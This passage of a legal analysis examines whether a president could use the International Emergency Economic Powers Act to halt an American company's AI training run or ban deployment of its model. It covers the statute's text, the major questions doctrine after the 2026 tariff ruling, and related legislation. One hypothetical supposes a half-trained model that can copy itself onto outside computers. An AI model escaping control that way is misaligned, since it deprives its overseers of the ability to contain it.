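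A developer with different contracts could be much more exposed. Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund owns the data center and rents it to the company, or a Japanese bank has a lien on the chips. Then a foreigner has an interest in the property that the order restricts, and even the narrow reading allows the president to prohibit its use. The president would still have to show that the threat came in substantial part from abroad, which a Japanese bank's loan would not establish.

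The outcome could thus depend on how a company finances its equipment, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. That is an awkward basis for AI safety policy, though less surprising in a law that Congress designed to freeze foreign assets.

### What Congress left out in 1977

The House Committee on International Relations drafted IEEPA, and its report on the bill, *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977, p. 15), lists four powers that presidents would have in a declared war but not under IEEPA. They are the powers to take title to foreign property, regulate purely domestic transactions, regulate gold or bullion, and seize records. A footnote gives two examples of domestic transactions that presidents had regulated under the Trading with the Enemy Act: American citizens hoarding gold and American businesses extending consumer credit.

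Earlier in the report, the committee wrote that the new powers should be "clearly limited to the regulation of international economic transactions" and that the bill therefore left out authority to "respond to purely domestic circumstances". The second remark concerns where the danger arises as well as the type of transaction, so a challenger could use it against an order that responds to a hazard inside an American laboratory.

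The omission reversed a change that Congress had made in 1933. As Casey and colleagues show, the original 1917 law exempted credits for transactions "wholly within the United States". Congress removed the exemption in March 1933, during the banking crisis, in a bill that was not yet in print when Congress passed it and that became law eight hours after its introduction. In 1941 President Roosevelt used the wider law to control consumer credit, relying on a clause about "banking institutions" that he interpreted to include shops that sold durable goods on credit.

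A judge can see the reversal in IEEPA's text without relying on the committee's account. The old clause on bank payments, which Roosevelt and other presidents had used at home, did not require any foreign interest. The current version, reprinted in the House rules manual, covers transfers and payments only "to the extent" that they involve a foreign interest.

The government can answer that Congress narrowed the banking clause but carried over the older law's wording on property with a foreign interest almost unchanged. Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor who testified before the committee's trade subcommittee, described the president's power over property under the older law as "virtually unlimited", so long as there was "at least some foreign connection". Congress knew of that view and kept the wording. On this reading, a "purely domestic" transaction is one without any foreign interest,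 so the term does not cover the transactions of a laboratory with foreign shareholders.

The committee's own example makes the broad reading hard to accept. The committee named consumer credit as something that presidents could no longer regulate in peacetime. Yet on the broad reading, a president in 1977 could have used IEEPA to control a department store's credit terms if the store had a single Canadian shareholder, because a foreigner would have had some interest in the store and its property. Large American retailers surely had foreign shareholders then, so the restriction would have accomplished very little.

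IEEPA lets a president prescribe definitions, so he might try to settle the matter by regulation, for example by defining "interest" to include a foreign shareholding of any size. When the committee proposed letting Congress veto such regulations, it cited an earlier use of this tactic, Roosevelt's treatment of shops as banking institutions. Courts no longer routinely defer to the executive's reading of an unclear statute, but it is uncertain how much latitude they would give a president who has express authority to define terms.

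The report's weight would depend on the justice. Jackson, who relied on the committee reports in the tariff case, would give it the most weight. Gorsuch would probably give it the least, since he warned in his concurrence against confusing legislative intentions with enacted law. Barrett looks for the meaning a reasonable reader would take from the statute and the surrounding law, so the rewritten banking clause would more likely persuade her than the committee's summary would.

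Roberts used the report to answer the government, which had cited it to show that Congress knew about the Yoshida decision on Nixon's tariffs when it passed IEEPA. He wrote in a footnote that the report "hardly helps the Government", because the committee had complained that presidents were turning the old law into something new. Kavanaugh had cited the same report in the government's favor, so he could not easily dismiss it in an AI case. He could still argue that a report may show what Congress knew without limiting the words Congress enacted.

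The challenger could also cite *Regan v. Wald* (1984), a case about travel to Cuba. In a footnote, the Supreme Court repeated the committee's list, including the absence of power over purely domestic transactions. The footnote was background, because the case depended on the older law. A lower court would still find it easier to cite the Supreme Court than a committee report, but it would have to decide what "purely" means.

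### Seven possible measures

The table applies this analysis to the three test orders and to four other measures a president might consider. It covers only the central grant of power and assumes the president has validly declared an emergency. Unless noted otherwise, the target is the San Francisco company.

| Measure | Verb | Object and property | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-halt order | Prohibit | Use of the company's chips and data center | The verb fits. The order fails on the narrow reading unless a foreigner has an interest in the equipment |
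| Deployment ban | Prohibit | Transactions involving the weights, servers and customer accounts | The verb fits. An order might reach service to foreign nationals but probably not to Americans |
| Compelled testing | Investigate; direct and compel | Use of the weights | Existing records are easier to obtain than new tests |
| Licensing | Regulate, or prohibit with exceptions | Use of chips or weights | It fits only where a ban would also fit |
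| Fee per training run | None | Irrelevant | It fails if it raises revenue, even when the property is foreign |
| Seizure of weights | At most, compel | Transfer of the weights | The government cannot take title. Temporary custody is arguable if a foreigner has an interest |
| Foreign-model ban | Prohibit | Transactions involving the Shanghai company's models | It fits, subject to the exemption for informational materials |

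Even compelled testing, which looks mild, could be hard to justify. The 1977 act, as passed, lets the president require people to produce "books of account, records, contracts, letters, memoranda, or other papers". The results of a safety test the company has already run would count as records, but a test nobody has run yet would not. To order a new test, the government would have to compel the company to use its weights in a particular way, and the foreign-interest requirement would apply again. Officials might instead demand the weights as a "record" and run the test themselves, but that would stretch a list of business documents to cover the company's main product.

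The power to demand information may nonetheless be the president's best option against a domestic developer. It extends to property in which a foreigner once had an interest, such as the Taiwanese chips, so the president could plausibly require the company to report where the chips are and what it is using them for. But this power exists to support IEEPA's main grant of authority, so a company could object if the inquiry had no prospect of leading to a lawful restriction.

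Licensing has a long history under these statutes. The Treasury used IEEPA's predecessor to prohibit all transactions with China except under license, then in May 1971 licensed most new ones while keeping older Chinese assets frozen. A president could use the same method by prohibiting large training runs in foreign-owned data centers and then licensing developers who accept inspections. He could not use a license to impose conditions on a data center that he had no power to close.

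The President probably could not charge a fee, paid to the Treasury, for every training run. Roberts described raising revenue as the defining feature of a tax, so the fee would likely fail for the same reason as the tariffs. The government could cite *Algonquin* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let President Ford charge license fees on imported oil. But Ford acted under a trade law that was worded more broadly and explicitly mentioned duties, and Roberts declined to extend that ruling to IEEPA. An order requiring a developer to spend $1 million on security would be different, because the money would not go to the government. A charge that covered only the cost of inspecting a run falls somewhere between the two, and the Court did not consider anything like it.

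Congress withheld the power to seize property most clearly. The House Committee on International Relations listed taking title to foreign property first among the powers it left out, and nothing suggests that it meant to let the president take title to American property instead. In the tariff litigation, a brief by the Constitutional Accountability Center (2025), a public interest law firm, cited Paul Stephan's essay "IEEPA Authorizes Asset Freezing, Not Seizing". In 2001 Congress made an exception for the property of foreigners who take part in an attack on the United States or in armed hostilities against it, but that exception would not cover a Delaware company's model weights.

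Freezing the weights is more plausible when a foreigner has an interest in them. IEEPA lets the president block property while he investigates, and the government used such a temporary order against KindHearts, an Ohio charity. The company would keep its file of weights but could not run, sell or further train the model. A freeze would give the government much of the benefit of a seizure, but it could violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. A court held that the KindHearts freeze was a seizure, though WilmerHale notes that courts disagree on whether freezing assets counts as one.

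The foreign-model ban avoids most of these difficulties because the Shanghai company owns its models. Trump used IEEPA in 2020 against TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) concluded from that episode that it was unclear whether IEEPA could properly regulate foreign collection of Americans' data. A ban on paid access to a Chinese model raises a simpler property question. It could even cover the copy of the weights on the American cloud provider's servers, because the provider only licenses the weights and the Shanghai company still owns them.

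The older weights that the company gives away are harder to classify. An American who downloads them pays nothing and may never deal with the company, but the company might keep legal rights in them, depending on the license and on whether copyright protects model weights. If those rights count as an interest under IEEPA, they could extend to new products built on the weights. An American startup that adapts a free Chinese model might then be more exposed to IEEPA than the San Francisco company, which trained its far more powerful model from scratch.

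## Would the major questions doctrine apply to an order against AI?

If a court reads IEEPA's phrase "any interest" narrowly, the training-halt order fails and the court doesn't need the major questions doctrine. Kavanaugh made the general point in a footnote to his tariff dissent that the government has already lost if a statute's words, on an ordinary reading, do not cover the power. The doctrine matters when the words could cover what the president did. A judge can then reject a reading she might otherwise accept, on the ground that Congress did not grant so large a power clearly enough.

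An AI company would therefore use the doctrine as a fallback argument. It would argue that even if a 3 percent foreign shareholding counts as an interest in the company's chips, Congress never clearly authorized the president to control American AI development on that basis. That argument is strong against a permanent licensing system for all large training runs but weaker against an order that stops one run.

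### How the doctrine works

In the leading major questions cases, an administration facing a serious problem claimed that a statute's general wording gave it a very large power. The table lists four of these cases and the tariff case, with the figures Chief Justice Roberts used in the principal tariff opinion.

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
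| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halting evictions nationwide | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Requiring workers to be vaccinated | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Moving the country's power plants off coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
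| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" student aid rules | Canceling student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "regulate … importation" | Tariffs on any product from any country | $4 trillion off the deficit and $15 trillion in trade agreements, by the government's account |

The government's reading was linguistically possible in each of the four earlier cases. As Gorsuch pointed out, the Court did not question that halting evictions helped contain COVID-19, and it accepted that closing coal plants would reduce emissions. The Court still ruled against the government, for two reasons that Roberts repeated in the tariff case. First, the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so judges should be slow to conclude that Congress has given much of it away. Second, in practice, Congress seldom makes such big decisions in vague language.

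In their brief, the government's own lawyers cited the trillions in the last row to show how much the country would lose without the tariffs. Roberts used the same figures to show that the question was major. A president defending an AI order could make the same mistake. The more vividly his lawyers describe the economic damage an uncontrolled AI system could do, the more easily the company can argue that Congress should have decided the matter.

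Roberts relied on four signals that the tariffs raised a major question:

- The claimed power was very broad, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop the president from using it.
- It was new.
- Its economic and political significance was larger than in any earlier case.
- It intruded on a core power of Congress, the power to tax.

He did not say how many of these signals a court needs or how to weigh them. Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh have all used the same four clues to judge whether Congress has clearly authorized a major power. They look at whether the power would have surprised people when Congress passed the law, how earlier administrations read the law, whether the power fits the official's usual job, and whether the wording is oblique. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh found that all four favored the president. Gorsuch found that only the third did, because trade is a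 normal part of a president's work.

Congress does not have to use particular words. Gorsuch wrote that "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff". General wording can also be enough. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), which Kavanaugh cited, the Court let the Biden administration require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers under a general power to set safety requirements for healthcare facilities. The statute did not mention vaccines, but the federal government regularly told such facilities what precautions to take. A president who ordered an AI developer to stop training could not point to a comparable history of supervising AI developers.

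### Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan

The six justices who rejected the tariffs gave three accounts of how a judge should handle a claim like this. All three accounts led to the same result for tariffs, but they might lead to different results for AI.

Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress. On his view, a president who claims an extraordinary power needs specific language, and general language is not enough even if it literally covers what he did. Gorsuch traces the idea to old cases about people who act on someone else's authority. In a 1786 case, a company of English knife makers, which had wide authority from Parliament to regulate its members, seized some forks that it considered badly made. The judges held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted a power to confiscate goods. He also quotes a judge in a 1765 case about a government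 search, who said that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive."

He also had a practical reason. If a court wrongly finds that Congress gave the president some power, Congress can take it back only by passing a new law, which the president will probably veto. Wrongly denying the power is easier to fix, because a president who needs it can ask Congress for it and will sign the bill.

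Gorsuch would presumably want the training-halt order to rest on language showing that Congress meant to let the president control American companies with slight foreign ties. The word "prohibit" does not show this, because it describes what the president may do, not whose property he may do it to. The phrase "any interest" does concern whose property is covered, but Gorsuch thinks such broad wording cannot support an extraordinary power by itself.

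Barrett sees the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context. In the student loan case, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children on an overnight trip to an amusement park. The trip is fun, but most people would say the babysitter exceeded her instructions. The parent did not need to forbid the trip, because nobody would expect a parent to permit something so large in such casual words.

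Gorsuch objected that common sense does not settle the babysitter example. If one parent left the children with the other parent, he wrote, the same trip might be fine. He thinks a rule about people who exercise borrowed authority counts against the babysitter, and that a similar rule counts against presidents. Barrett replied that she had never claimed common sense alone explains the cases, and that she considers the Constitution part of the context too. But she would not reject the most natural reading of a statute just to keep a decision with Congress, because she thinks courts should not "get in the way" when the Constitution lets Congress hand over a power.

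Barrett's babysitter example can be adapted to AI. Suppose the parent says, "Don't let any strangers near the kids," and the babysitter cancels the family's internet service because strangers can contact the children online. The instruction arguably covers that, but few parents would think they had authorized it. A company could make the same argument if a president used a law on foreign property to shut down a data center in Texas. But Barrett also accepts "less obvious" clues that Congress granted a power, whereas she thinks Gorsuch would require precise language. Evidence that lawmakers in 1977 expected presidents to control American companies through minor foreign interests might therefore satisfy her but not Gorsuch. The evidence from 1977 mostly suggests that lawmakers did not expect this.

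Kagan would not use the doctrine. She reads the provision in the context of the wider statute and applies a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress usually delegates. Of the 99 actions she counted, tariffs stood out because the other 98 impose "penalties, restrictions, or controls on foreign commerce". A training halt is a restriction, so it passes the part of this test that tariffs failed. But it may not restrict *foreign* commerce, because she described all eleven of the statute's objects as kinds of transactions "involving foreign property", which does not seem to cover chips that an American company owns.

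The government could quote Kagan's earlier dissents to her, as Gorsuch did. An order to stop a hazardous training run resembles a vaccine mandate or a halt to evictions more than a tariff. She would probably answer that different statutes delegate different powers. She said this to Gorsuch in a footnote, where she also told him that he had not converted her to his view.

### The signals applied to the two domestic orders

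The training-halt order is narrow on its face. It affects one company and one run, and it ends when the Secretary of Commerce certifies that the run may continue. But a court would also consider the legal theory behind it, which would cover most large American companies. The tariff opinions addressed both the size of the tariffs and the size of the power the president claimed. According to Gorsuch, the government acknowledged at oral argument that a later president would have the same latitude and could tax gasoline cars to fight climate change. A judge in an AI case would probably ask whether a later president could close car factories on the same theory, and the government would need a better answer than it had in 2025.

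Both orders would be new, but their economic significance is harder to judge. If the halt left $2 billion worth of chips idle for several months and delayed a product, it would hurt the company badly, but the harm would be small compared with the nearly $50 billion in the eviction case. The Court has never set a minimum, and Roberts described the costs in *West Virginia* only as billions of dollars. But that case was about where the whole country gets its electricity, which is a different sort of problem from a delay at one company, even a very large one.

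The deployment ban would reach further because it affects customers as well as the developer. If 40 million Americans used the model, the ban would affect about half as many people as the vaccine mandate did. This comparison somewhat overstates the company's case, since users who lose one AI model can switch to another, while workers under the vaccine mandate could not choose a different federal rule. But users could not switch to a comparable model if the president banned every model above some level of capability. American technology companies spend far more than $50 billion a year on AI chips and data centers, so an order covering the whole industry would be major by any measure the Court has used.

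Courts also consider political significance, and even the order against one training run could qualify as a major question on that ground. The government would be asking a court to accept that Congress settled much of today's debate over pausing AI when it passed IEEPA in 1977.

The last signal, intrusion on a core power of Congress, favors the government. Neither order raises revenue, and Roberts wrote that the doctrine applied "with particular force" because tariffs involve the power of the purse. But "particular force" implies that the doctrine has some force elsewhere, and the vaccine and coal cases had nothing to do with taxes. Congress also has a constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states, which it would ordinarily use to make a rule about domestic training and sales. The Federalist Society's announcement for a panel discussion, *Major Questions Doctrine from West Virginia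 v. EPA to Learning Resources*, listed as an open question whether the doctrine now applies to all delegated power or only to core powers of Congress. The earlier cases make it difficult to defend limiting the doctrine to core powers, though a court could still demand less clarity when no tax is involved.

### Does the word "prohibit" settle it?

The government would say that the doctrine is irrelevant, because Congress spoke clearly when it put the word "prohibit" in the statute.

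The government would add that IEEPA has always authorized measures with huge consequences. Kavanaugh noted that neither the challengers nor the majority disputed the president's power to embargo all imports from a given country. A full embargo on China would cost Americans far more than a pause in one training run. In another footnote, he warned that Roberts's reasoning, taken at face value, would also prevent a president from imposing import quotas under IEEPA, since quotas can affect the economy even more than tariffs. Roberts did not say that IEEPA bars quotas, and Kagan wrote that they fit the statute well. If an embargo raises no difficulty under the doctrine, an IEEPA order cannot be suspect merely because its effects are large.

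This is a good argument against applying the doctrine mechanically to every large action a president takes under IEEPA, but it does not help much with the two domestic orders. In an embargo, every forbidden transaction has a foreign country or its nationals on one side, so the foreign interest is obvious and the government can rely on the word "prohibit". The training-halt order also easily fits the word "prohibit", but the government's case depends on the phrase "any interest", and a court would look for clarity in that phrase.

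The company could cite older cases about federal power over domestic life. In a 1980 workplace safety case, four justices refused to assume without a clear mandate that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor "unprecedented power over American industry". In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a federal chemical weapons law against a woman who had tried to injure a personal rival with an arsenic-based compound. The law's definition of a chemical weapon literally covered the compound, but the Court refused to apply the law without a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes. *Bond* resembles the company's case because it also involved a law about international dangers and a domestic target. But the rule in *Bond* protects the states' authority over ordinary crime, and a multibillion-dollar training run is well within what Congress may regulate.

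The company's argument gets weaker as the foreign interest gets stronger. A halt at a foreign-owned data center fits the statute's description. A judge who demanded clearer authorization would be asking Congress to mention AI by name, and even Gorsuch denies that the doctrine requires that. For the same reason, the doctrine would probably offer the Shanghai company little protection from the foreign-model ban.

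### Stopping one run or licensing them all

The president might have specific evidence about the run in Texas: foreign agents have broken into the company's network, and engineers have found that the half-trained model can copy itself onto outside computers. If he ordered a 60-day halt, it would look like an ordinary use of IEEPA except for its American target, since presidents mostly use the law against named people and organizations. The order would be temporary, and the facts behind it would apply to nobody else. A court might well decide that it raises no major question and go straight to whether a foreigner has an interest in the property.

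An order could instead forbid any training run above a certain amount of computing power without a federal license. It could apply to every company, have no end date, and let the Commerce Department decide what counts as safe, how long applicants wait and who may appeal. Such an order would be much closer to the coal case, where the Court thought that Congress would probably want to make the "basic and consequential tradeoffs" itself. Licensing AI involves similar tradeoffs, such as how much economic growth to give up for safety and whether small developers should bear the same costs as large ones. IEEPA doesn't specifically address any of them.

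The government's legal theory might be the same whether it halts one company's training run or the whole industry's, which is awkward for the government. If the order rests on the foreign origin of the chips, the company will argue that the president has claimed authority over the whole industry and chosen to start with one member. The government would do better to rely on something particular to that training run, such as a foreign lender's lien on the equipment, so that a ruling in its favor would not apply to every other company.

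A president might also try to get the effect of a licensing system through individual orders, for example by stopping the five largest developers in the same week and then lifting each order when the developer accepts inspections. No case on the doctrine settles how a court should treat this. But Roberts judged the tariffs as a program, including the president's frequent changes to them, and a judge who took the same approach would consider the five orders together.

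### Is the doctrine weaker after the tariff case?

Commentators disagree about how much of the doctrine survived. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argued in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". He sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the result would have been different without it. He also thinks Barrett's support for the doctrine is "nominal at best" because she describes it as ordinary interpretation.

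Levin is probably right that the doctrine did not decide the tariff case. Barrett wrote that the "most natural reading" of IEEPA excludes tariffs, and Kagan's group agreed, so at least four justices did not need the doctrine to reach that result. Kavanaugh claimed that only Kagan's three held this view, but that is hard to reconcile with Barrett's opening sentence. The doctrine could still be strong in a case about domestic AI. Kavanaugh called himself "a strong proponent" of it, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. With Roberts and Gorsuch, five justices accept the doctrine as a real constraint on the executive, without counting Barrett. *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly advises that a majority of the Court is still willing to use the doctrine, though not in every case about executive power.

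The doctrine may have become stronger in one respect. Most of the earlier cases concerned agencies, and a president could have argued that it did not restrict him personally. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) notes that Roberts applied it in full to the president's own actions. Only three justices joined that part, but Kavanaugh did not claim an exemption for presidents. The firm expects challengers to use Roberts's reasoning against sanctions and export controls, which are closer to an AI order than tariffs are.

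Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, likewise thought the decision could reshape delegated power well beyond trade, but called the doctrine's future far from settled. Amar and Mazzone (2026), in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*, suggested that the justices' argument about the doctrine may prove the most lasting part of the case. That argument is of limited help to a trial judge reviewing an AI order, because none of the three accounts of the doctrine had a majority.

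### Counting the votes

No justice has addressed using IEEPA against an AI company, so any vote count is an inference from the tariff opinions. If the same nine justices heard the case and stayed consistent with those opinions, and the president had validly declared an emergency, the result would depend on how they read "any interest" and whether they regarded the order as domestic or foreign.

If most of the justices read "any interest" narrowly, the San Francisco company wins without needing the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could comfortably join such a ruling, and so could Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, making six votes against the president. The three tariff dissenters might join too, since none of them has endorsed the idea that a minor shareholding gives the president control of an American company's equipment.

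Suppose instead that all nine justices think the ordinary meaning of the words covers the order and see it as a domestic measure. Kagan's group, which does not rely on the doctrine, would then uphold the order. Roberts and Gorsuch would vote to strike it down, probably with Kavanaugh and Alito, who support using the doctrine in domestic cases. Thomas has a further reason to join them, because he wrote in his tariff dissent that Congress cannot delegate its power to make rules that take away life, liberty or property, and gave the regulation of commerce among the states as an example. Barrett's vote is the least certain because she is reluctant to depart from the most natural reading. The president would lose 5–4 or 6–3, with a majority like the one in the student loan case.

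The president's best chance is to persuade the Court that IEEPA's text covers the order and that the order concerns foreign affairs, where Kavanaugh would not apply the doctrine. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might then vote with Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson to uphold it 6–3. Roberts and the two justices who signed his discussion of major questions would dissent. The coalition would be unusual, but each member could join it without contradicting anything in the tariff opinions.

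The narrow reading seems the most likely outcome for the training-halt order and the deployment ban as described, because their foreign links are slight. The second and third counts become realistic if the facts change. A foreign-owned data center would make the government's textual argument much easier, and evidence that a foreign intelligence service was about to steal the model would make the order look more like foreign policy.

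## What do past practice and Congress's record on AI show?

Six justices joined the part of the tariff decision that makes two historical arguments, so a lower court hearing an AI case could use them without choosing between the justices' views of the major questions doctrine. The first is that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in about half a century, and the second is that Congress had expressly granted tariff powers in other statutes. An AI developer could make the first argument fairly well, but the second is harder to adapt because Congress appears never to have expressly given anyone the power to stop an AI model.

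### Why the Court cared about history

Presidents' failure to use a power is evidence that they lack it only if they had reasons to use it. Presidents after 1977 often wanted tariffs. The Supreme Court noted that they imposed tariffs on products from car tires to washing machines, always under other laws, while regularly using IEEPA for other purposes. If IEEPA had contained a tariff power without the trade laws' limits, some administration would probably have noticed. Even President Nixon first justified his 1971 surcharge under trade laws, and the government turned to IEEPA's predecessor only after an importer sued.

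In support, Roberts cited *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), a case that fits an AI developer's situation better than it fit the toy companies'. The Federal Trade Commission had power over unfair competition in interstate commerce, and it tried to stop a candy maker's sales within Illinois. The Court refused to allow this, partly because the commission had claimed no such power for a quarter of a century, which the Court found significant for officials who "presumably would be alert to exercise it". A president who issued the training-halt order would similarly be extending a power over foreign dealings to a company's domestic business. The government could also quote *Bunte*, because the Court said that a power Congress has actually granted is not lost through disuse.

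The argument about other statutes rests on the limits Congress attaches when it explicitly grants tariff powers. One law caps tariffs at 50 percent, and another requires the International Trade Commission to investigate and hold public hearings. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) describes the ruling as barring the use of IEEPA as a "shortcut" around these laws. Kavanaugh replied that the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box" and could try the others.

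If a court struck down the training-halt order, the president might have no other statute to rely on. A judge could infer from that that Congress has kept the decision for itself. The judge might also hesitate to leave the country without a legal means of stopping a dangerous model, but that is a reason for Congress to act and does not change the law it enacted in 1977.

### IEEPA orders on technology

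Since 2019 presidents have used IEEPA for several controls on technology. In each, the foreign party is the reason for the restriction.

| Measure | What it restricts or requires | Foreign party |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain order (2019) | Buying, importing, installing or using communications technology that the Commerce Department finds too risky | A supplier controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction of, a foreign adversary |
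| Cloud customer-identification order (2021) | Tells Commerce to write rules making US cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are; also allows limits on some accounts | The customer |
| Outbound investment order (2023) | US investment in certain Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology | The company receiving the money |
| Kaspersky ban (2024), under the 2019 order | Selling and updating Kaspersky antivirus software in the United States | The Russian parent company |
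| Connected-car rule (2025), under the 2019 order | Importing or selling cars with certain Chinese or Russian software or hardware | The supplier or carmaker |

None of these measures restrained a purely domestic activity, though the Kaspersky ban comes closest. Commerce barred new sales of Kaspersky software to Americans from July 2024 and updates from the end of September, but it did not penalize people who kept using the software. Because Kaspersky sold through a subsidiary in Massachusetts, the ban stopped an American corporation from selling software to American customers, as the deployment ban would. But Commerce acted because the Russian government could give orders to the parent company in Moscow, and the San Francisco company has no such parent.

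The connected-car rule has a similar limit. It bars Chinese-controlled carmakers from selling covered cars in the United States, even cars they build in American factories. The government could correctly cite both measures to show that IEEPA applies to sales inside the country, at least where a foreign adversary controls the seller.

The 2019 order partly supports the government on the foreign-interest requirement. Trump wrote that a foreigner's interest in property could include an interest in a contract to provide the technology, so the executive has for several years read "any interest" to cover more than ownership. But he paired that reading with a separate requirement about foreign adversaries, so the order is weak evidence that a passive foreign shareholder is enough to meet the foreign-interest requirement.

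President Biden's October 2023 order on AI relied on different laws for foreign and domestic training runs. Biden used IEEPA to have Commerce propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. For companies developing powerful models in the United States, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, and asked only for information, including the results of safety tests. He did not use IEEPA for domestic training, but that may be only because his lawyers considered the 1950 law a better fit for collecting information. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished either set of rules.

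The outbound investment program shows that IEEPA rules can depend on how a model is trained. Treasury's regulations, which took effect in January 2025, bar Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A president could copy that threshold into a domestic order, but he would still have to explain why IEEPA covers the property. Treasury had an obvious explanation because the money was going to a Chinese company.

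### Laws Congress has passed

Four other statutes bear on AI, and each gives the executive an express but limited power. Some are stronger evidence than others that IEEPA does not give the executive power over a domestic developer.

**Foreign-controlled apps.** After courts blocked Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, Congress passed a law in 2024 on apps controlled by foreign adversaries. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing such an app in the United States unless the owner sells it to someone outside the adversary's control. The law names TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, and lets the president add others. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The law might not apply to an ordinary chatbot, because the provision for other companies is aimed at services where users can view each other's content.

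The 2024 law is some evidence that Congress thought IEEPA inadequate for banning foreign software. But the main obstacle in 2020 was IEEPA's protection for information and personal communications, so the law is weak evidence on whether IEEPA covers foreign-owned property. The law's definition of foreign control is more useful to the San Francisco company. Congress treated an app as foreign-controlled if people based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owned at least 20 percent of the company behind it or could direct that company. On the broad reading of IEEPA, the statute would apply if a fund from any country held a 3 percent stake. A judge could not treat a 2024 definition as the meaning of a 1977 phrase, but the contrast makes it seem less likely that Congress would choose the broad reading.

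The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the closest AI counterpart to the tariff statutes. In it, Congress expressly authorized controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and told the president to set up an interagency process to identify that technology. The power covers exports, including the release of technology to foreigners inside the United States, but not an American company's service to Americans. A president who used IEEPA to restrict that service would therefore be bypassing a limit Congress had set.

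In response, the government can point to export controls. After an earlier export law lapsed in 2001, presidents used IEEPA to keep the whole system running until 2018, and Congress tolerated it. That history shows that IEEPA can support a large, permanent regulatory program, including rules on what an engineer in Texas may tell a foreign colleague. But the program concerned exports throughout, so it is not a precedent for regulating Americans' dealings with one another.

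The Defense Production Act plainly applies to American companies at home. The president can require them to give defense orders priority and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. He might conceivably divert scarce chips from a training run to a military project. But Congress set conditions on using the allocation power in the civilian market, including a finding that the material is scarce and critical, and it did not include a general power to halt dangerous private work. A court could reasonably conclude that when Congress wants a president to direct domestic industry, it grants that power explicitly.

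**Outbound investment.** In December 2025 Congress put a version of the outbound investment program into the annual defense bill, giving Treasury permanent authority to restrict American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, in China and several other countries. This is the best evidence in the record for the government, because a president had used IEEPA to create an AI program and Congress built on it. The new law does not imply that the original program was illegal, since legislators often codify a program to make it harder for a later president to abandon. But the law still concerns American investment in foreign companies.

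### Bills that have not passed

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted a law authorizing the president to stop a domestic AI training run or deployment, or to have voted down a proposal to grant that power. Courts give more weight to a considered rejection than to inaction. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court noted that Congress had repeatedly rejected proposals for a national program resembling the one the Environmental Protection Agency had devised. AI developers cannot yet cite a comparable record.

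In the clearest AI vote, on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the dispute over state laws has continued in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would keep state laws that are more protective. None of this helps a court decide what a president may do under IEEPA, but it confirms that legislators regard AI regulation as a decision for them and the states.

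The Remote Access Security Act is more relevant. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that the House passed it in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. If the House thought it needed a new law to stop people abroad from using servers in the United States, a court should be skeptical that a president already had the power to stop users inside the country. But the bill would amend export law, and its supporters did not have to take a view on IEEPA.

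Chip exports also had the best chance of action before the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push to add stricter controls to the year-end defense bill. Bills on the safety of domestic models will have to wait for the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for them. But The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that the filibuster, presidential vetoes and divisions among Democrats could keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 elections.

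One pending proposal is the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed a law that let the executive stop models under stated conditions, the AI record would start to resemble the tariff record, and a president who ignored those conditions and used IEEPA would face the same "shortcut" objection that Trump's tariffs faced. If Congress voted the bill down, a developer could cite the vote as a rejection of that power. Either outcome would be stronger evidence than Congress's present silence, though neither would change the text of IEEPA that Congress enacted in 1977.

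In 2024, the Center for American Progress suggested exploring IEEPA for dangerous AI models. It has since changed its emphasis, arguing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### The June 2026 order, the framework and the accord

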